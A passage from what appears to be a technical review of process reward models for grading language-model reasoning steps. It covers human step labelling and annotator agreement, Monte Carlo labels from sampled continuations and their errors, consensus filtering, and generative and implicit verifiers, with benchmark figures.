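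These results look much better for step labels than the 2022 results, which also favored them slightly. Choosing answers with the PRM instead of the ORM removed about 5% of the wrong answers on GSM8K in the 2022 study and about 21% on MATH in the later one. Lightman and colleagues had a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. The 2022 PRM had also started as a copy of the ORM it was compared with. Any of these differences could help explain the larger gain, but neither study isolates their effects.

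In the smaller experiment, Uesato and colleagues had people check the reasoning itself to measure how often a right answer came with a wrong step. Lightman and colleagues did not measure this, because they graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers.

### Where annotators disagree

Judging a step takes some skill even in grade-school mathematics. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate labelers on solutions where three of the researchers had agreed on the first mistake, and accepted only 21. They later dropped four for disagreeing too often with the other labelers, which removed 21% of the training data.

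The remaining annotators agreed on the first mistake in 92% of the training solutions that two of them had labelled. On the solutions used to measure trace error, all of which had correct answers, agreement on whether the reasoning was sound was 87%. That sounds nearly as good, but most of it would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

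Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.915 for the training solutions but only 0.34 for the solutions with correct answers. With 87% agreement, a kappa of 0.34 implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Chance agreement is this high because most of these solutions are sound, and two annotators who nearly always approve will nearly always agree.

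Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a clear mistake, while a flaw in one with a right answer can be subtle. This is a problem for step labels, because checking only the final answer misses wrong steps in solutions with right answers. In one example from their appendix, an annotator marked a correct solution as a trace error because of a blank line. A verifier trained on PRM800K may also learn less about right answers reached through wrong steps than the dataset's size suggests, since its selection method strongly favoured solutions with wrong answers.

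*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) criticises PRM800K on other grounds, arguing that it covers only mathematics, that its three labels are coarse, and that annotators had only to reach a minimum level of agreement, which leaves room for unreliable labels. Users of the dataset also have to decide what "neutral" means. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), which reuses the dataset to train a verifier, treats a neutral step as error-free but not the best choice.

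Labelers seem to disagree more about whether a step is useful than about whether it is right. *PRO-Step* (2026), a study of models that search for documents before answering, compared labels from two language models given the same instructions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The researchers attribute the low figure for reasoning to the subjectivity of judging whether a passage adds "new useful information". In a separate check of 50 solutions, they agreed with 84% of the machine labels.

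### Harder problems and longer traces

The earliest datasets contain short solutions, with about six steps each in the 2022 data and eleven in PRM800K. Reasoning models now write far more before they answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) analysed 1,803 correct traces from one such model, MiniMax-M2, and counted 740,399 steps, or about 410 per trace. To make human annotation manageable, the researchers had software propose labels for the types of reasoning, then reviewed and corrected them.

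A long trace often includes a false start that the model later notices and abandons. The 2022 rule counts every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, even if the model recovers, while the 2023 rule leaves those steps unlabeled. Labels made under either rule therefore contain little information about how to recover from a mistake, which is much of the purpose of a long trace.

The solutions have also become harder to judge. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematical experts labeled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. They counted a step as incorrect if it contained a mistake, built on an earlier one, or relied on a claim that the solution hadn't properly justified. By this standard, 42% of the steps were incorrect. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only four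 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. A leading open PRM that had scored 78.3 on an older test of finding the first error scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

The work took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution. The annotator of the greatest-common-factor solution in PRM800K labeled all of it in less than five minutes. At the olympiad rate, 800,000 labels would take about 215,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work for one person. Even the olympiad solutions are short, at about nine steps each, because Pandit and colleagues asked the models for exam-style proofs and did not label the longer reasoning behind them.

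*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 human step labels on 1,000 attempts by agents at tasks such as web research and customer service. Steps that depend on a mistake count as wrong until the agent corrects it or moves on to an unrelated subtask. Reasonable exploration that achieves little, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead, gets a neutral label. Two annotators labelled each attempt and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767.

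That is a good result for such open-ended work, but the annotators had official solutions and suggested labels from three language models. Fan and colleagues provided these because people had labelled the harder tasks inconsistently in pilot studies. The shared suggestions may have raised agreement somewhat, although the final labels matched each model's only 67% to 72% of the time. In successful attempts, 4% to 14% of the steps were wrong, depending on the type of task, so checking only the result misses errors here too.

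Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call it an open question whether verifiers trained on mathematics work in fields with less clear-cut reasoning. To help answer it, their paper *FindTheFlaws* provides expert-marked errors in mathematics, medicine, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. *LSR-Ben* (2026) adds a human-annotated test in logic and science.

Most of this newer human data is for testing verifiers. *Hard2Verify* and *AgentProcessBench* together have about 1.3% as many step labels as PRM800K. For training data, researchers increasingly have models label the steps and people check the labels. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which trains a verifier for data analysis, one language model finds and explains errors, experts check the resulting error categories, and another model assigns the final labels. The researchers compared a sample with expert judgements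 before labelling the rest. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation remains the central challenge for PRMs, and automatic labels can be less reliable than human ones.

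## Can steps be labelled by sampling continuations?

A developer who knows the answer to a problem can label a step in its solution without anyone reading it. The developer cuts the solution off after the step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many of the completions reach the reference answer. Researchers call the result a Monte Carlo label, after methods that estimate quantities by random sampling. It estimates the value of the step, but most papers that rely on it treat it as a label for correctness, which causes many of its errors.

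### Math-Shepherd

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, built a large training set this way. They label step h of a solution as follows:

1. Keep the problem and the first h steps, and delete the rest.
2. Have a model called the completer write N continuations, each ending in an answer.
3. Compare each answer with the reference answer.
4. Set the soft label to the share of continuations that succeed. Set the hard label to 1 if at least one succeeds, and to 0 otherwise.

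If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. With only eight samples, the soft label is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.17. The hard label would also be 1 if only one continuation had succeeded, or if all eight had.

Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completer with N = 8 and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly for convenience, since soft labels made no substantial difference. They then used the verifiers to choose among 256 solutions per problem.

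| Policy | Test | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

The researchers also used the PRM in reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of every step. Mistral-7B rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an ORM's reward instead, the same model reached 81.8% and 31.3%. These were strong results for open models in 2023. After this training, selecting answers with the PRM was less accurate than a majority vote on MATH (41.1% against 42.3%). The researchers thought this was probably because the policy had improved too much for the PRM to judge its answers well.

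To check the labels, Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and N = 4 continuations, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. More continuations made them less accurate. If the completer succeeds from a step with probability q, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, the same formula as for a prover with several attempts.

If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten (q = 0.1), the step gets a positive label 34% of the time with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Using fewer continuations makes the opposite error more likely. A correct step in a hard problem may also have q = 0.1, and with four continuations it gets a negative label 66% of the time. No choice of N can separate these two steps, because for any given N the chance of a positive label depends only on q.

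### Fewer continuations with OmegaPRM

Sampling eight continuations after each step of a 16-step solution requires 128 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that needs fewer. A PRM can learn from labels that stop at the first mistake, as PRM800K's do, so OmegaPRM uses binary search to look only for that mistake. In this invented example, a solution with a wrong answer has its first mistake at step 11.

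| Check after step | Successes out of 8 | Where the first mistake must be |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | Steps 9–16 |
| 12 | 0 | Steps 9–12 |
| 10 | 2 | Steps 11–12 |
| 11 | 0 | Step 11 |

Four checks use 32 continuations instead of 128. For M steps and k continuations per check, the number of continuations falls from kM to about k log₂ M.

The search works only if continuations succeed before the first mistake and never after it. If one continuation had recovered after step 12, the search would have moved on to steps 13–16 and treated the real mistake as correct. To reduce such errors, Luo and colleagues removed problems that were too easy or too hard for the model.

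OmegaPRM also stores its continuations in a tree, where solutions with the same opening share a branch. A failed continuation is itself a solution with a mistake somewhere, so the algorithm can search it next. To choose one, it adds a bonus for rarely visited points to this score:

0.5^(1 − c) × 0.9^(length / 500)

Here c is the share of continuations from the same starting point that succeeded, and length is in tokens. A failed continuation of 500 tokens scores 0.83 if seven of eight continuations succeeded, and 0.49 if only one did. The algorithm therefore favours failures from points where the model usually succeeds, much as Lightman and colleagues favoured convincing wrong answers.

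With the same computing budget, labelling every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million. Luo and colleagues trained on a random 1.5 million of OmegaPRM's labels. They aimed to split each solution into about 16 pieces of similar length, rather than at line breaks, because they thought a step need not be a complete thought.

The abstract reports that Gemini Pro improved from 51% to 69.4% on MATH, but most of that gain came from voting. A plain majority vote over 64 solutions scored 67.2%. Weighting the votes by OmegaPRM's scores added 2.2 points, while using scores from a PRM trained on PRM800K added 0.4. For Gemma 2 27B, the plain vote scored 54.7%, and weighting raised this to 57.2% with the PRM800K-trained model and 58.2% with OmegaPRM.

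### What the labels get wrong

Sampling continuations is a sound way to estimate value, and Setlur and colleagues used it for that purpose. It fails in several ways as a test of whether a step is correct.

A capable completer can recover from a wrong step. In an example from *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the task is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution correctly reaches 3 × 7 × 481 but then treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. A completer that corrects this error can still reach the right sum, 3 + 37 = 40, and the wrong step then gets a positive hard label. A PRM trained on such labels gave the step a score of 0.89.

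A weak completer causes the opposite error, making a correct step look wrong because the completer can't solve the rest of the problem. A continuation can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning, as in the digit-cancelling example, and still count as a success.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the first two kinds of error against human labels. When sampling placed the first mistake too early, the completer usually had a low success rate on the problem. When a strong Qwen model placed it too late, the model usually had a high success rate on the problem. A weaker Llama model's late placements were spread more evenly across easy and hard problems.

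Using a stronger completer therefore replaces one kind of error with another. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels from PRM800K, and agreement ranged from 61% to 67%. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 65.5%, while a 32-billion-parameter general model reached 63.1%. These figures are far below the 86% that Wang and colleagues found on grade-school problems.

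*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) suggests that models are especially likely to recover from a step that is invalid only because earlier steps are missing or out of order, since a strong model can fill the gap. This is untested, but it would help explain why PRMs overlook such faults.

False approval probably does more harm than false rejection. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that a verifier that rejects good steps mainly makes a search take longer, while one that approves bad steps can steer it to a wrong solution. For best-of-N, the paper proves that false approvals limit how good the selection can get, however many solutions there are to choose from. False rejections mainly raise the number needed. For problems with images, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that positive labels based on very few successful continuations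 behave in training like negative labels flipped to positive.

### Sampling compared with judges and people

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of Monte Carlo labels. Alibaba's Qwen team, which had set out to use such labels, applied the Math-Shepherd method to about 500,000 problems, with six to eight solutions per problem and eight continuations per step. The resulting PRMs chose among eight solutions less accurately than a majority vote. They were also much worse at finding mistakes than a PRM trained on the smaller PRM800K dataset.

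The team then compared sources of labels. They labelled one set of 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling and once by having a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judge each step. They tested the resulting verifiers on ProcessBench, in which a verifier has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with errors and the accuracy on solutions without errors.

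| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Sampling (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and used the least data. Models trained on sampled labels had a higher F1 on GSM8K (74.0 versus 68.2) but a lower one on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH (19.8 versus 44.3).

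The order is almost reversed in best-of-8, though the differences are small. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-8 counts only final answers, so rejecting a solution that has a wrong step but a right answer can't raise a verifier's score and may lower it. ProcessBench contains 94 such solutions to MATH problems. A verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the mistake in 9.6% of them, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 50%.

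Several open PRMs had in effect become outcome models. Four of them, including Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

The team also found that verifiers trained on sampled labels chose better solutions when they used only the last step's score, while verifiers trained on labels from people or the judge did better with the product or minimum of the step scores. Multiplying suits scores for the correctness of each step, but a value estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed. For example, the four-step solution in the earlier table of progress is right, but the product of its values (0.50, 0.75, 0.60 and 1.00) is only 0.225.

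### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by keeping a solution only if sampling and the judge agreed on where its first mistake was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on them did much better than the one trained on all the sampled labels, but only about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. At this scale, filtering reduced the amount of training data needed but didn't produce a better PRM than the judge's labels alone.

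The team repeated the filtering on 3 million samples and kept 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels had worked about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Zhang and colleagues argue that a soft label below 1 trains the verifier to treat a correct step as partly wrong. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better on unfiltered data, where a PRM trained on them classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels.

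Requiring only one of the eight continuations to succeed for a positive label worked best, and results got worse as the requirement rose. A stricter rule excludes some wrong steps from which a continuation happened to recover, but it also rejects more correct steps in hard problems.

The team released two PRMs trained on the filtered data.

| Verifier | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
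| Majority vote | 66.2% | – |
| Qwen PRM, 7 billion parameters | 67.6% | 73.5 |
| Qwen PRM, 72 billion parameters | 69.3% | 78.3 |
| Qwen ORM, 72 billion parameters | 68.9% | 38.9 |

Both PRMs found errors better than the judge that had helped label their data, which scored 61.2 when prompted to find errors. The larger PRM was far better than the ORM at locating mistakes but only 0.4 points better at choosing answers. When the solutions came from a 72-billion-parameter policy, the ORM chose answers better by 0.1 points. Zhang and colleagues left using these PRMs in reinforcement learning to later work.

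### Cleaning the labels

Consensus filtering needs a large judge. Ding and colleagues looked for a way to do without one, using a completer with only 1.5 billion parameters. They accepted right-answer solutions without further sampling if the completer usually solved the problem, and sampled continuations only for wrong-answer solutions to such problems. Near the first apparent mistake, they replaced hard labels with

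label = min(c / s, 1)

where c is the share of continuations that succeed after the step and s is the completer's success rate on the whole problem. With three successes out of eight, the label is 0.75 if the completer solves the problem half the time, and 1 if it solves it three times in eight or less. A step thus loses credit only when it lowers the chance of success, which brings the label closer to progress.

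This took 6% of the computation of ordinary sampling. The PRM scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. Adding data from two larger completers raised the score to 59.1. The lead came mostly from easy problems. On OlympiadBench, the version trained on more data classified only 47.8% of sound solutions correctly, compared with 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels.

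Xie and colleagues returned to using a judge but gave it a narrower task. A 7-billion-parameter model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step being labelled. If it did, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the earlier example with three successes out of eight, the hard label would change from 1 to 0 if all three had corrected the step. This check can't fix the labels of correct steps that the completer failed to build on. For those, the researchers train a PRM, replace labels that differ greatly from its scores with those scores, and train again, for three rounds.

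With 128,000 starting solutions, the verifier's ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the retraining. The gain was smaller in practical use. With solutions from a 14-billion-parameter policy, best-of-8 accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, which only matches the 75.8% from a majority vote. Even after the judge's corrections, the hard labels agreed with human labels on only about 70% of steps. Xie and colleagues did not try the verifier in reinforcement learning.

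Other recent methods use sampling to compare each step with an earlier point. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) compares the value after each step with the value before the solution began. It accepts steps until the value falls clearly below that starting level, then rejects that step and stops. It assigns no label when the samples can't settle the comparison, or when the model never solves the problem from the start, since the value then can't fall any lower. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which is about writing tests that expose software bugs, judges a step by its success rate relative to the previous step's, instead of accepting any step from which a sample succeeds.

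Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, do without sampled continuations and build recovery into the verifier. For each step, the verifier predicts the chance that the step breaks sound reasoning and the chance that it repairs faulty reasoning. The probability p that the reasoning is sound then changes as

p after the step = p × (1 − break) + (1 − p) × repair

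If p is 0.90 and the next step has a break probability of 0.80 and a repair probability of 0.10, p falls to 0.19. If the step after that has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.70, p rises to 0.75. The mistake gets a low score and the recovery a high one, whereas a hard Monte Carlo label could be 1 for both. Gan and colleagues trained the verifier on a fifth of PRM800K together with labels for whole solutions. The verifier beat the Qwen team's PRM by an average of 5.6% in beam search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning.

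Verifiers that reason before they judge are now also an alternative to those trained on sampled labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model both ways. It scored 61.7 on ProcessBench when trained on labels made by Ding and colleagues' method, and 77.7 when it learned to write out its checks, with rewards only for judging whole solutions correctly.

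## Can language models judge steps themselves, with few or no step labels?

A conventional PRM returns only a number for each step, whereas a generative verifier has the language model write out its check of the step before giving a verdict. Recent language models can already check a good deal of mathematics when prompted, so generative verifiers need far fewer step labels, and some need none.

### Writing the check first

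For the digit-cancelling line in the earlier school example, a conventional PRM returns 0.30 and nothing else. A generative verifier might write that 16/64 means 16 divided by 64, that crossing out a digit in each number is not a division, and that the step is therefore incorrect. A person can read the objection and decide whether it is sound. To get a number as well, the system asks whether the solution is correct and reads the probabilities of the two possible answers:

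score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

The easiest way to get such a verifier is to prompt an existing model. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried this with several open reasoning models in *Process Reward Models That Think* and found them unreliable. Changing a few words of the instructions could shift the results by three or four points. A 14-billion-parameter model gave no usable verdict on 13% to 19% of solutions, depending on the test set. Some models solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached the output limit. The 14-billion-parameter model's accurate checks were mostly under 3,000 tokens long, while many of its inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000.

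Khalifa and colleagues fixed most of this with a small amount of training. They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept a check only if it had the right format, ran to at most 4,096 tokens and agreed with the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which cover about 8,100 step labels, and fine-tuned other reasoning models to imitate them. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter version of the resulting verifier, ThinkPRM, took an hour and a half on one GPU.

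ThinkPRM outperformed a verifier that was built from the same base model, trained on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K's training set, and gave verdicts without first writing out a check. ThinkPRM's count of 8,100 labels slightly understates how many it used, because it covers only the checks that passed the filter, and rejecting the others also took labels. Much of the training also seems to have taught capable models to finish a check in a usable form. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained the most, and before training it had given no usable verdict on more than half of the solutions.

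Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, used no human step labels. They started from 7,500 MATH problems with known answers and made their training data as follows:

1. A 7-billion-parameter model writes solutions to each problem.
2. A second model samples 32 to 128 continuations from each step, with more for harder problems, to estimate the step's value.
3. A step counts as correct if the value after it is at least 0.8 times the value before it. A fall from 0.50 to 0.35 therefore makes the step incorrect, although a hard Monte Carlo label would still be 1.
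4. QwQ-32B analyses each step in words and writes a short program to test it. The system runs the program and adds the output to the text, and QwQ-32B then names the first wrong step, if there is one.
5. The researchers discard the whole solution if the two sets of labels disagree on any step.

The last rule removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples. GenPRM learned from these examples to check steps the same way, using a written analysis, a program and the program's output. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the same labels without the checks, it scored 60.0 on ProcessBench, compared with GenPRM's 75.2. Most of the improvement came from the written analysis, and running the programs added a little more.

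Written checks can also help a policy revise its work, which a score alone cannot do. Zhao and colleagues gave two policies GenPRM's comments on the steps GenPRM had rejected. Three rounds of revision raised their average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 45.7% to 51.5%. Comments from a general reasoning model of the same size raised it only to 47.2%.

### What the writing costs

A conventional PRM scores every step in one pass over the solution without writing any text, whereas ThinkPRM typically writes between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens per solution. Suppose a policy writes 64 solutions of 500 tokens each, and the verifier checks each one four times at 2,000 tokens per check. The policy writes 32,000 tokens and the verifier writes 512,000. In reinforcement learning, the verifier would have to check every training solution. For a run with as many solutions as R1-Zero's, checking each one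 just once would take more than 10 billion tokens.

Developers can, however, choose how much compute to use for verification. The system can sample several checks and average their scores, or make the verifier continue a check with a phrase such as "Let me double check". Khalifa and colleagues found that, for the same number of tokens, the two methods worked about equally well, with separate checks slightly ahead. In their tests, eight checks were hardly better than four. Zhao and colleagues gained more from averaging eight checks, especially on hard problems. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests light or staged verification when a system must check many solutions quickly. For example, a verifier that uses little compute could pass only the doubtful cases to one that uses more.

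Writing out the judgment also introduces problems. Khalifa and colleagues report that ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they are a poor measure of how doubtful a step is. They also found that ThinkPRM was more likely to reject later steps once it had called one incorrect. This hardly matters for finding the first mistake, but it would distort rewards for a policy that makes a mistake and then recovers.

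### Step scores from token probabilities

*Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* takes a different route to avoiding step labels, with no written checks. In this 2024 paper, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) train an ordinary ORM but define its reward in an unusual way. They start with two copies of a language model, train one (π_θ) and leave the other (π_ref) unchanged as a reference. The reward for a solution is

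reward = β log [π_θ(solution) / π_ref(solution)]

where β is a scaling constant, set to 0.05 in their experiments. The reward is positive if training has made the solution more probable and negative if it has made it less probable. In the simplest version, the labels and the loss are the usual ones for an ORM.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Adding up the terms that belong to step h gives that step's score:

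score_h = β Σ log [π_θ(token | all earlier text) / π_ref(token | all earlier text)], summed over the tokens of step h

For example, if each of a step's 40 tokens is 10% more probable under the trained model than under the reference model, the step scores 0.05 × 40 × log 1.1, or about 0.19. Yuan and colleagues call the trained model an implicit PRM because it was trained without step labels.

They also prove that the running total of these scores behaves like a value. If Q_h is the total after step h, then

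Q_h = β log (average of e^(reward/β) over the reference model's continuations from step h)

This is a kind of average that gives extra weight to high rewards. It approaches the ordinary average when β is very large and the maximum when β is very small, so it lies between what soft and hard Monte Carlo labels estimate. Each step's score is the change in the total, so it measures progress without sampling any continuations.

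The result is weaker than it sounds. The proof relies only on probabilities adding up to one, so the equation holds for any two language models, including ones that have learned nothing about mathematics. The rewards in the average are those the trained model itself would give to the continuations, and they match the real outcomes only if the training has generalised well.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, identify a related problem, which is that training constrains only the total score for a finished solution. If a wrong solution has three steps and a total of −3, the loss is the same whether the steps score 0, −3 and 0, or −1 each. Only other solutions with similar steps can favour one split over another, and the model may settle on one that reflects formatting instead of reasoning. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor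 Implicit Reward Model?*, found that reward models generally, when they use this log-ratio, generalise worse than those with a separate output for the score, even with the same data, loss and base model, because they rely more on superficial features of the tokens.

Yuan and colleagues give evidence that their method helps choose solutions, but not that it locates mistakes. In best-of-N selection, the version trained with the ORM's loss did slightly better than a verifier trained by Math-Shepherd's method on the same problems, and used about one thirty-ninth of the computation for data and training. Scoring takes more computation because both the trained model and the reference model have to run. Compared with using an ordinary PRM, this increased the total computation for best-of-N by about 50% with a 7-billion-parameter policy and about 10% with a 70-billion-parameter policy. Leaving out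 the reference model after training reduced accuracy little or not at all. New outcome labels are also easy to obtain, and a later method, PRIME, uses them to keep updating an implicit PRM while the policy trains.

Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but train its average per token to predict the final outcome at every point in the solution, not only at the end. An ordinary ORM learns to estimate value in the same way, and the step signal is again the change from one point to the next. With a very small model, this raised the ProcessBench score from 25.4 to 39.1, which is still low.

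Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, return to a conventional PRM and train it on outcomes alone. After each step t, their verifier estimates the probability p_t that the solution already contains a mistake. Training compares the final outcome with a weighted average of these estimates:

predicted chance of failure = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = e^(p_t/α) / Σ_j e^(p_j/α)

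The weights are larger where a mistake seems more likely, and a smaller α widens the difference. With an α of 0.2, estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 give about 0.85, compared with a plain average of 0.48. Using only the highest estimate would fit the weakest-link idea more directly, but when Jia and colleagues tried it, the verifier soon turned into an ORM. The last estimate alone is enough to predict the outcome, so the earlier ones became meaningless.

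Like an ORM, this verifier learns to accept wrong steps in solutions with right answers, such as the digit-cancelling line.

### Rewarding only the verdict

Fan and colleagues combine written checks with outcome labels in a method called TIPS, short for Thinking-Induced Process Supervision. It trains a generative verifier by reinforcement learning in five stages:

1. The verifier receives a problem and a solution divided into numbered paragraphs.
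2. It writes out its check, then a label of 1 or 0 for every paragraph, and finally a verdict on whether the answer is correct.
3. It does this several times for the same solution, with some randomness.
4. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the known outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The step labels have no effect on the reward.
5. A variant of GRPO turns the rewards into advantages and applies each attempt's advantage to all of its tokens, including those of the check and the step labels.

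One solution in the paper evaluates 0 raised to a very large power and concludes that the answer is 1, citing the rule that a positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. A check that points out that this rule is for an exponent of 0, not a base of 0, will probably end in the verdict "incorrect" and be rewarded, while a check that approves the step will probably end in "correct" and get no reward. Over many solutions, training should therefore favour checks that find real mistakes, even without step labels.

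The verifier trained on a small set of 3,200 solutions to MATH problems, going through it once. Most of the gain depended on the written check. When Fan and colleagues had the same 4-billion-parameter model give its labels and verdict directly, in about 48 tokens instead of 1,829, its ProcessBench score rose by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points with the check. Without the check, the verdicts also became less accurate.

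### What a check must reveal about the steps

Fan and colleagues support this argument with a result from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. An outcome that is equally likely to be right or wrong has one bit of uncertainty, and a certain outcome has none. Let

- R be the network's internal representation of the problem and solution before it writes anything;
- Z be the written check;
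- Y be the true step labels;
- D be the true outcome;
- P_e be the share of wrong verdicts.

H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains given R, and I(Z; Y | R) is the information that the check adds about the steps. H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty of an event with probability P_e. The bound is

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The check must provide at least as much information about the steps as the initial uncertainty about the outcome, minus an allowance for wrong verdicts and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even with perfect step labels.

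The proof has two parts. First, if the verdicts are usually right, little uncertainty about the outcome can remain once the check is written, so the check must have supplied the information that removed the rest. Second, some of that information may be about the outcome but not the steps. The amount is at most the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known, and the last term subtracts this.

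These invented values show how the guarantee can disappear. A bound below zero guarantees nothing.

| Situation | H(D given R) | Wrong verdicts | H(D given Y and R) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable case | 0.9 bits | 10% | 0.1 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Shortcut to the verdict | 0.5 bits | 10% | 0.1 bits | −0.07 bits |
| Unreliable verdicts | 0.9 bits | 30% | 0.1 bits | −0.08 bits |
| Loose link between steps and outcome | 0.9 bits | 10% | 0.5 bits | −0.07 bits |

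The model can take a shortcut if it can tell the outcome without checking the steps, for instance because it recognises the answer. Its verdicts on steps start out unreliable and stay so unless training improves them. The link between steps and outcome is usually close in mathematics but looser for agents, which can take only reasonable actions and still fail because they missed a necessary one. TIPS improved step judgements on agent tasks too, but by less.

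A weak base model may not learn to check steps soundly even when the three terms are favourable. Fan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a counterpart that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Both became better at verdicts. The counterpart's step labels also improved and then held steady, but the ordinary model's got worse after a brief improvement. The researchers suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the checks start getting shorter, which can be detected without step labels.

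The bound cannot exceed one bit, because the outcome is either right or wrong. Finding the first mistake in a ten-step solution, or determining that there is none, can take up to about 3.5 bits, because there are eleven possibilities. A verifier could solve the problem independently, see that its answer differs from the solution's, and write only that there is a mistake somewhere. If the outcome depends entirely on the steps, that check would satisfy the bound without locating the mistake. Evidence that TIPS can find mistakes therefore has to come from the experiments.

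Those experiments are encouraging, but the verifier's explanations are less reliable than its labels. Two annotators examined its output on 60 solutions. It had placed the first mistake correctly in 47 of them, and had also explained the mistake correctly in 38 of those 47.

Khalifa and colleagues got a much worse result from outcome labels. They trained one version of ThinkPRM on 128,000 checks whose label for the last step matched the outcome, and another on 65,000 checks that matched the human labels on every step. The first version was substantially worse, despite having almost twice as much data. Outcome filtering and TIPS can both reward a bad check that reaches the right verdict by luck. But ThinkPRM only imitated the accepted checks, which another model had written, while TIPS also makes the verifier's own failed checks less likely. This difference in training may explain the worse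 result, and so may the small base model that Khalifa and colleagues used for the comparison. Neither study tested the two methods on the same model.

### Shared blind spots

A judge may make the same mistakes as the model it judges, especially if both come from the same family or learned from similar data. If a policy treats 481 as prime, a judge that does the same could approve the step, and reinforcement learning would strengthen the error.

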